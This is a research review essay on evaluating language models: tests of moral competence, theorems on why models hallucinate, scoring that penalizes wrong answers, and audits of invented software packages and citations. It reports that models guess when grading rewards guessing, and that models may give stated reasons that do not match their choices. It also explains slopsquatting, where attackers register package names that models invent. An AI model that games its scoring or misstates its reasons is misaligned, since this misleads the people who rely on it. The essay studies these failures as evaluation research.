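Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found this pattern in real data, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They compared the predictions of GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with the average ratings that 940 people gave 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the predictions clearly differed from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. One model used nine different scores and the other 16,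 while the human averages had 57 different values. Averaging may explain some of this difference in variety, since an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on the scale.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that researchers had been asking models the wrong question. Researchers often ask a model for its rating many times and treat the answers as if they came from different people, but the answers vary too little. The models' estimates matched human opinion better when Dillion and colleagues instead asked what share of people would choose each rating, or how widely the ratings would spread. The team tested this on 144 scenarios rated by 727 US adults and on 38 questions from a survey in 32 countries. The models remained poor at estimating their own errors.

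The reply shows that models can predict the range of moral opinion better than their own ratings suggest. But predicting opinion well does not require having any moral views.

### Three obstacles to testing competence

In a paper published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, argue that existing tests measure whether a model gives good moral answers (moral performance), not whether it gives them because of the morally relevant facts (moral competence). The difference matters to someone deciding whether to let a model help allocate organ transplants, because they cannot test every case it will handle. Good answers on the tests are a much stronger reason to expect good answers in new cases if the model is responding to the morally relevant facts than if the test cases resemble its training text.

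They call that resemblance the facsimile problem, the first of three obstacles they describe. A model has trained on the classic dilemmas and decades of commentary, so it can reproduce a good answer without working one out. They therefore want adversarial questions, which are new and designed to make the familiar response wrong.

One of their examples involves artificial insemination (UAB Reporter, 2026). A man who raises a child conceived with his own father's sperm is also the child's half-brother. A model that relied on the case's resemblance to incest might raise the usual objections to incest, although nobody in the case has had sex with a relative.

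Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose writing each question with parts that researchers can swap, some morally relevant and some not.

Testing whether a model's moral verdicts depend on moral reasons requires changing both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details of a case. Suppose a model revises its verdict after eight of ten relevant changes. That looks like sensitivity to reasons if it revises its verdict after only one of ten irrelevant changes, but not if it does so after seven. Tests that change only labels or wording make only irrelevant changes, so a model that gave the same verdict on every case would pass them.

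The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism. Acceptable answers vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law, so no single answer key would suit a model used worldwide. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures, which would be slow and would still leave disagreement within each culture. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, does not think current systems are morally competent but says future ones might be. The paper proposes tests but reports no results from them.

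### The case against scoring verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues object to answer keys even within one culture. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated models' ethical abilities. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, often the majority view of crowdworkers.

One argument is that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that combining their views does not produce a correct answer and may not even produce a consistent one. Suppose three people agree that Ana should keep a promise if and only if it is binding and keeping it would harm nobody. The first thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only that the promise is binding, and the third thinks only that keeping it is harmless. Two of the three then believe that the promise is binding, two believe that keeping it is harmless, and two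 believe that she need not keep it. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead require a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society require of one another. A reasonable adviser's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, rest on adequate reasons and agree across similar cases, and its mistakes are understandable. This test still requires moral judgement, because somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends. But it makes the examiner's task easier, because people who disagree about the best answer can often agree that a particular answer is indefensible.

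Of the 69 papers, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts.

### High-minded reasons for ordinary choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a mismatch between models' reasons and their choices. They used the six stages of moral reasoning proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that he cannot afford and that would save his dying wife. For each stage, the table gives a typical reason, the share of the models' answers across six dilemmas, and an approximate share for people.

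| Stage and basis of judgement | A reason in Heinz's case | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison. | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | He should steal if having his wife back is worth the risk to him. | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Others' expectations | He should steal, because a good husband would. | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Law and order | He shouldn't steal, because society depends on obeying the law. | 10% | 50% |
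| 5. Rights and social agreement | He should steal, because laws exist to protect people and her right to life outweighs a property right. | 55% | 15% |
| 6. Universal principles | He should steal, because anyone in anyone's place would have to put a life first. | 31% | 5% |

The 13 models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. LLM judges assigned the stages. Every model's average stage was between 5 and 6, including one with only 8 billion parameters. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

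Some models also gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 for choices that fitted stages 3 and 4 better. This was most common in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least common in two large models trained to reason. Across all the models, however, reasons and choices were strongly associated. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that post-training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without teaching them to reason that way.

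A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its choices would be the best evidence that its good moral answers don't rest on moral reasons, but such a mismatch is hard to interpret. In Kohlberg's theory, stages describe the reasons for a choice, and people can argue for or against the theft in the Heinz dilemma at any stage. A grader who calls a choice low-stage therefore has to guess the reason behind it.

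Kasat and colleagues also found the models unusually uniform. Average stages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61, whereas people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. They report a consistency coefficient above 0.90 and conclude that the models' responses to different dilemmas are logically indistinguishable. That conclusion goes too far, because two answers can both appeal to rights and still respond to different facts, a difference that a stage score would not capture. The coefficient also treats the dilemmas as raters of the models, so a high value means that the models rank in much the same order from one dilemma to the next, not that a model gives every dilemma the same answer.

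A moral philosopher might also argue at stages 5 and 6 about all six dilemmas, so the models' difference from the average adult is not suspicious in itself. All six dilemmas are classics, and the models could have learned such arguments from published discussions. The study does show that nearly all of these models use elevated moral language, so that language cannot help anyone tell a competent model from an imitator.

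### A model trained on its own judgements of arguments

If models' moral arguments don't affect their verdicts, training models to argue better should not improve those verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested this at Google DeepMind with a small version of the open model Gemma 4 (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026).

They took dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*, and had a larger model write each one in formal logic as a situation $P$ and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. A program then checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both:

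$$P\wedge D_1 \text{ possible},\qquad P\wedge D_2 \text{ possible},\qquad P\wedge D_1\wedge D_2 \text{ impossible}$$

Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed a screening meant to prevent the model from settling on an easy compromise. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then made 56 judgements, comparing every pair of arguments in both orders. Training made the kinds of argument it preferred more likely, and no person or outside model supplied the reward.

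The model's preferences between arguments were reasonable. On pairs of human-written arguments, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it preferred the same argument regardless of which came first. The table shows its results on moral tests it had not trained on.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
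| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" more often, gave definite answers more readily and changed its answers less when the options were reordered. It was also more likely to accept a user's description of the situation, and it became slightly worse at interpreting fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the user's question.

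Examples in the prompt had a similar effect without training. With four chosen examples, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the reordered dilemmas. It also sided with the storyteller less often, but it became more likely to accept the user's framing, doing so in 29.0% of posts.

The increase from 5.2% to 7.5% is small and relies on the model scoring its own answers, though scoring by a larger model from the same family also showed an increase. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once in each version of the experiment. The most important result here doesn't depend on the size of that increase. Reversals fell by more than half while moral judgement did not improve, so giving the same answer when the options change position is weak evidence of competence.

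### Moral concepts inside the models

Another approach is to examine the numbers a model computes while processing text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) searched these numbers for five concerns that a theory in moral psychology treats as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study covered 14 open models, seven trained only to predict text and seven post-trained versions of them.

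At each layer, or processing step, a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$. To find a direction for care, the researchers averaged these lists over a set $A$ of scenarios about care and subtracted the average over a set $B$ of other scenarios:

$$\mathbf v=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf h_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathbf h_j$$

They then measured how far Reddit posts, which people had labelled by moral concern, lay along each direction. All five concerns were distinguishable in all seven models trained only to predict text, though some of the separations were modest. The result guarantees only that, at whichever layer worked best, a post about a concern scored higher than a comparison post somewhat more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

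Models first learn to tell questions of loyalty from questions of harm before post-training. Post-training strengthened such distinctions in some models and weakened them in others. It may also teach models to sound principled, as Kasat and colleagues suspect.

Yu and colleagues also added a multiple of a direction to the model's numbers while it answered a questionnaire about moral values, replacing $\mathbf h$ with $\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v$. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, a larger $\alpha$ steadily raised the model's score for that concern, and a negative one lowered it. In four models, they broke the directions into finer components, such as those for physical suffering and emotional distress, which could also shift the answers.

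This is good evidence that a model has more than moral words. It contains distinctions that people would recognise as moral, and they can affect what it writes. But having a concept does not mean giving it the right weight, since a novelist who writes convincing villains also needs the concept of cruelty. Pushing a model along a direction shows that the direction can change an answer, but not that the model relied on it without the push. To show that, researchers would have to suppress the representation of harm while a model judges a case about harm, and check that the verdict changes while verdicts on unrelated cases stay the same.

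### Reasons that come after the verdict

People, too, often find reasons for their moral judgments after making them. In interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, many people condemned a harmless act of incest between adult siblings and did not change their minds when they ran out of reasons. If these people can still be morally competent, it would be unfair to judge a model incompetent merely because its explanation came after its answer.

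Snoswell and colleagues' account of justification suggests a fairer standard. On their view, a justification is worth having only if whoever gives it would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases. Reasons that bind in this way help people cooperate by letting them predict what others will do. A reason that someone thinks of after making a judgement can meet this standard if it governs their later judgements.

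*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on trolley-style dilemmas. ChatGPT supported each answer with well-phrased arguments but did not apply them consistently from one answer to the next.

Researchers could turn this standard into a test for both models and people. Suppose a model advises a doctor to withhold a grim prognosis because the news would distress the patient. The researcher then presents a patient who finds uncertainty more distressing than bad news. If distress was the reason for the advice, the advice should change for this patient, but not when only the patient's name changes. A further case could pit the answer supported by that reason against one that sounds more admirable, such as a speech about honesty and dignity. Kasat and colleagues propose pairs of this kind, in which a model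 that only imitates moral talk would be expected to choose the speech.

The altered cases have to make sense. Dillion and colleagues criticise an earlier study of rewording for including scenarios such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", which would confuse people too. Asking people to answer the same cases would catch this problem and show how often they give a reason for one verdict and then don't follow it in the next.

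Because the test compares a model's answers with its own stated reasons, examiners need not agree on the right answer to each case. But a model that consistently advised the cruellest option, and gave cruelty as its reason, would pass, so examiners would still have to judge whether the reasons were acceptable.

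## Why models guess when they do not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Collins and his co-authors call this habit of answering without a reliable basis the "response imperative". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, say models do this because learning to predict text leaves them unable to tell some false statements from true ones, and because developers' tests then reward them for guessing.

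### Writing true statements and recognising them

To write only true statements, a model has to avoid all the false ones that look equally plausible, which is at least as hard as recognising which statements are true. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary test. Half of its items are true statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods, each equally likely to be drawn.

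The test applies to a base model, before any post-training. The model counts as calling a statement true if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $m$ is the share of test items it misjudges, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

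Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. The inequality requires only a weak form of calibration. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output to which the model assigns a probability above $1/|E|$. This difference should be small after pre-training, because if it were large, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, and training would tend to make that change.

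The factor of two comes from the two ways of misclassifying a statement. A model that classifies a tenth of the falsehoods as true gives each a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates one of them at least a tenth of the time. A model that classifies some truths as false gives those truths very low probabilities. If it is calibrated, it still generates low-probability statements about as often as the training text contains them, and most of those will be false. The two error rates add up in the model's output, but $m$ averages them because truths and falsehoods each make up half the test.

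Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the threshold, so every date is classified as false. This is wrong for the true half of the test, so $m$ is 1/2 and the inequality gives an error rate of at least $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

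The inequality assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, and it is informative only when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. The same lower bound would apply to any system fitted closely to the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time, so some critics are too specific when they blame word prediction itself.

Some errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid such mistakes, but no model can work out a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday.

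### Facts seen only once

A model has to guess any birthday that its training text does not contain. Researchers can estimate how often this will happen by counting the birthdays that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection mentions birthdays 100 times, and 20 of those mentions concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. About 20% of further mentions would then concern somebody new. The model's errors should fall mainly on these unseen people, not on the 20 whose birthdays appear once.

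Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{k}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples that appear once, $k$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), and $N$ is the number of training examples. If $s$ is 20%, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact floor is a little lower. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration it is 18%, and with one million it is under 8%. They also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to $s$, so nobody could prove a much higher floor under the same conditions.

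Under those idealised conditions, each answer is random and unrelated to the others, there is only one way to write it, and people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Real users may ask more about obscure people, and real training text contains mistakes, so a base model's error rate could easily be higher.

### What the theorems leave open

This result extends one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considered a model that writes without a prompt, after training on documents that each contain at most one fact, always a true one. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, where and why. If half of the training posts about such facts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. The theorem sets no minimum rate of invention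 for facts that appear repeatedly, so it does not explain invented references to well-known papers.

Kalai and Vempala caution against concluding from their title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, and less so afterwards. A model can also look up facts in a database while it writes.

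However, giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions a model will very probably hallucinate if it produces any statements from outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. They call producing such statements innovation. A model that only repeated statements from its training data would not hallucinate.

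The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for mathematics, where rules connect what a model has seen to what it has not. The AI proofs of 2026 went beyond the training data, and a computer could check them.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies an endless game without prompts. An opponent secretly picks a "language" (an infinite set of strings) from a collection the player knows. Each round, the opponent reveals one string from the set, and the player must produce another string from the set that the opponent has not yet revealed.

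For example, the set might contain all multiples of some secret number. If the opponent reveals 12, the player can answer 24, 36 and so on without ever being wrong, although these may be only a small part of the set. Earlier work showed that the player can always eventually stop making mistakes if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered one, two, three and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some uncountable collections are harder. For any rate above zero, up to and including 100%, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest long-run share of wrong answers the player can achieve.

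We can infer little from this about how often a chatbot must err. Every language that a finite computer program can define belongs to one countable collection, so the unavoidable error rates apply to collections that programs cannot fully describe. The player must also produce a string in every round and cannot pass or look anything up.

None of these theorems shows that a system able to search or answer "I don't know" must make mistakes. The 2025 analysis does cover such systems, but its floor on errors is lower for a less calibrated model. A calibrated base model answers "I don't know" only about as often as that answer appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem sets no useful floor on this system's errors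 because the system is badly calibrated. Search helps in another way, since a fact the system has retrieved is no longer unseen. The system can still make mistakes if the source is wrong, or if the search finds nothing and the model guesses.

### Grading that rewards a guess

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why models still guess. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by guessing, and no chance by leaving the answer blank. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes the same comparison and objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes an ordinary guess sound like madness.

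The remedy they propose is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$, and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering and 0 from abstaining. The first is larger exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
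|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers can also change which model scores higher. For example, one model might get 60 answers right and 40 wrong, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. The first model leads 60 to 50 if only right answers count, but the second leads 40 to 20 if each wrong answer loses a point.

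Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh this scoring, so developers should build penalties for wrong answers into the main tests and state them in the instructions. Without a stated penalty, the instructions don't show how cautious a model's answers should be.

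The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a model would gain by guessing. It does not show that models guess mainly because developers pursue test scores. That claim needs evidence, and the paper offers its survey of tests but no experiment that changes the grading during training. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's experiment with the caliph's letter gives indirect support, because GPT-5 mostly stopped inventing evidence once the prompt allowed it to report none. But permission to abstain does not always work, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays despite having it.

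### Scores when wrong answers cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero.

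When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. The current version has 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. According to Artificial Analysis, models answer without search or other tools, so the test measures what they recall.

The table gives the published accuracy and net scores. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The remainder is partial answers and abstentions, which the published figures do not separate. Rounding could change the calculated figures by about a point.

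| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Current | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis tested two Gemini models on the same questions, and the results are the clearest evidence that a model can guess less without knowing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as its predecessor but gave little more than half as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy when Artificial Analysis tested it, but its many wrong answers put it third on net score.

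Claude Fable 5.2 improved differently, giving fewer wrong answers mainly because it got more right. It leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and it left about the same share of questions without a full answer as Fable 5.1 did in Artificial Analysis' earlier results. Scores from the two benchmark versions are not directly comparable, but the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the gain. Leaked questions are also an unlikely cause, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

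Fable 5.2 still guesses often. It gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it did not get right, a figure Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score was no higher than the third-placed entry's 64, so it must have got at most about two-thirds of the questions right and left roughly a third without a full answer.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of three points, Fable 5.2's net score would fall from 67 to 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher if it answered at least half the questions correctly. This assumes that neither model would change its answers if told about the higher penalty.

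The hallucination rate is misleading by itself. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to more than half of the questions it had declined to answer, it would give no more false answers, but its rate would rise to about 75% because correctly answered questions drop out of the total.

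Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

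## Invented software packages and references

Some hallucinations are hard to count because a factual answer can be partly right. Software packages and references are easier to check because each one either exists or doesn't. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, so a reader can check a model's recommendation by looking up the name there. Readers can also look up cited articles and court decisions, although the indexes for these are less complete.

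An attacker can find out which package names models tend to invent, then register malicious code under those names, a practice called slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads, so a developer who follows the model's advice may install the attacker's code. An invented reference gives a claim false support, which matters most when doctors or courts rely on the claim. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* cites a New York judge who warned that invented cases waste the court's and the opponent's time and may damage the reputation of the judges named in them.

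### Package names in 2024 and 2026

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Together the models invented 205,474 different package names.

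Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected about 40,000 outputs from each. The first version, from May 2026, reported that 4.62% to 6.10% of package mentions referred to invented packages. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and lowered the range to 3.63% to 5.02%.

The earlier versions had treated many valid import names as invented packages, and fixing this made up most of the correction. A package's name can differ from the name programmers use for it in code. For example, a program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line "import yaml".

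### Per mention or per output

Churilov reports two rates:

$$r_{\text{mention}}=\frac{\text{invented package mentions}}{\text{all package mentions}},\qquad r_{\text{output}}=\frac{\text{outputs with an invented package}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

Suppose model A answers all of 100 prompts and names two packages in each answer. Eight of its 200 mentions are of invented packages, each in a different output, so its invention rate is 4% per mention and 8% per output. Model B refuses 40 of the 100 prompts and names two packages in each of its 60 answers. Six of its 120 mentions are of invented packages, each in a different output, so its rate is 5% per mention and, counting refusals as outputs, 6% per output. Model A has the lower rate per mention but the higher rate per output.

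The same thing happened with the real models. The last column of the table leaves out refusals by dividing the rate per output by the share of prompts the model answered.

| Model | Rate per mention | Rate per output | Refusals | Rate per answered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
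| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per output, though its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 per output could be chance. The rankings differ mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, about 12,600 programming questions. Without refusals, it ranks third per output, still ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it names fewer packages per answer. The rate per output makes a model look better when it fails to return usable code. A developer deciding whether to trust a particular package name needs the rate per mention.

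### What the repetition supports

The lowest rate did not improve between 2024 and 2026, with GPT-4 Turbo at 3.59% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at a practically identical 3.63%. The comparison may favor Claude Haiku 4.5, because Churilov's corrections lowered the 2026 rates by about a fifth and nobody has applied them to the 2024 results. If GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell by the same proportion, it would be about 2.9%.

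The differences in rates between models did shrink. The five newer models are within 1.4 percentage points of one another, whereas the averages for commercial and open models were 16.5 points apart in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the repetition, has a rate similar to those of the commercial models. But part of the narrowing comes from the choice of models, since the original study included small open models. Churilov warns that similar models still in use may have rates like those of 2024.

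The five models are also not the strongest of late 2026. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap models, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested old findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. They class invented package names as "weakened", meaning the problem is smaller than in the original study but is not mostly gone. This is compatible with Churilov's result, since the average across models can improve even if the best model does not.

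Even a low rate of invention gives attackers names to register. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when a model wrote them, people registered only 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The list of 104 was accidentally public during that time, but people registered names on it no more often than other invented names. The comparison could have detected only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

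### References that models supply on request

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. A program searched for each title in four indexes, and people reviewed the possible matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

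Refusals affect this ranking too. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, with invented references in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented references 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented references in 13.0% of its responses. Opus 4.8 is slightly safer for someone who won't check the references, but Sonnet 4.5 is more useful to someone who will, because it identified a real paper with a working identifier 76.6% of the time, compared with at most 38% for Opus 4.8.

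A reference can also be partly invented. Among references that identified a real paper, the journal was correct in 97.1%, but the list of authors was correct in only 51.7%. Typically, the model gave the correct first author and made up the others.

Queen and Zou repeated a 2023 test in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were fake. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other recent models still did.

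These two models are newer than any that Topaz and colleagues tested, but the tasks also differ. A model writing a review can choose well-known works, while each biomedical passage needed a source on one narrow point. The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts the most errors for such sources, because few training texts mention them. The biomedical test was also unusually hard because in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had been fabricated in a published paper, so there was no original to recall. Models could still pass by naming any real paper, even an irrelevant one.

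### Invented references in published papers

Researchers audit published papers because tests that ask a model for references do not show how many invented ones authors catch before publication. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one such audit, which Topaz's team reported in a letter to *The Lancet*. The team's program compared references that had an identifier with the official records for those identifiers. When a reference did not match its record, the program searched four indexes for the title.

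A program that checked 97.1 million references found 4,046 invented ones, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers, most of which had only one or two. One paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. About 9% of the references the program classed as invented may be real. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate how many invented references the program missed, and excluded references without PubMed identifiers.

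Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided judging individual references. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in large indexes and measured how many had no match. Some had no match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase. In simplified form, the estimate for a month is

$$H_t=n_t\,(u_t-u_0)$$

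where $n_t$ is the number of references that month, $u_t$ is the share without a match, and $u_0$ is the share before language models came into wide use. If the unmatched share rises from 1.5% to 1.9% among a million references, the estimate is 4,000 inventions.

By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.39% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law). Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued after August.

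Both audits cover PubMed Central, and they agree much more closely on the trend in invented references than on the rate. The *Lancet* audit found about 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues' rate implies roughly 1,400. The *Lancet* count is low partly because it leaves out references without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more real sources that the indexes lack.

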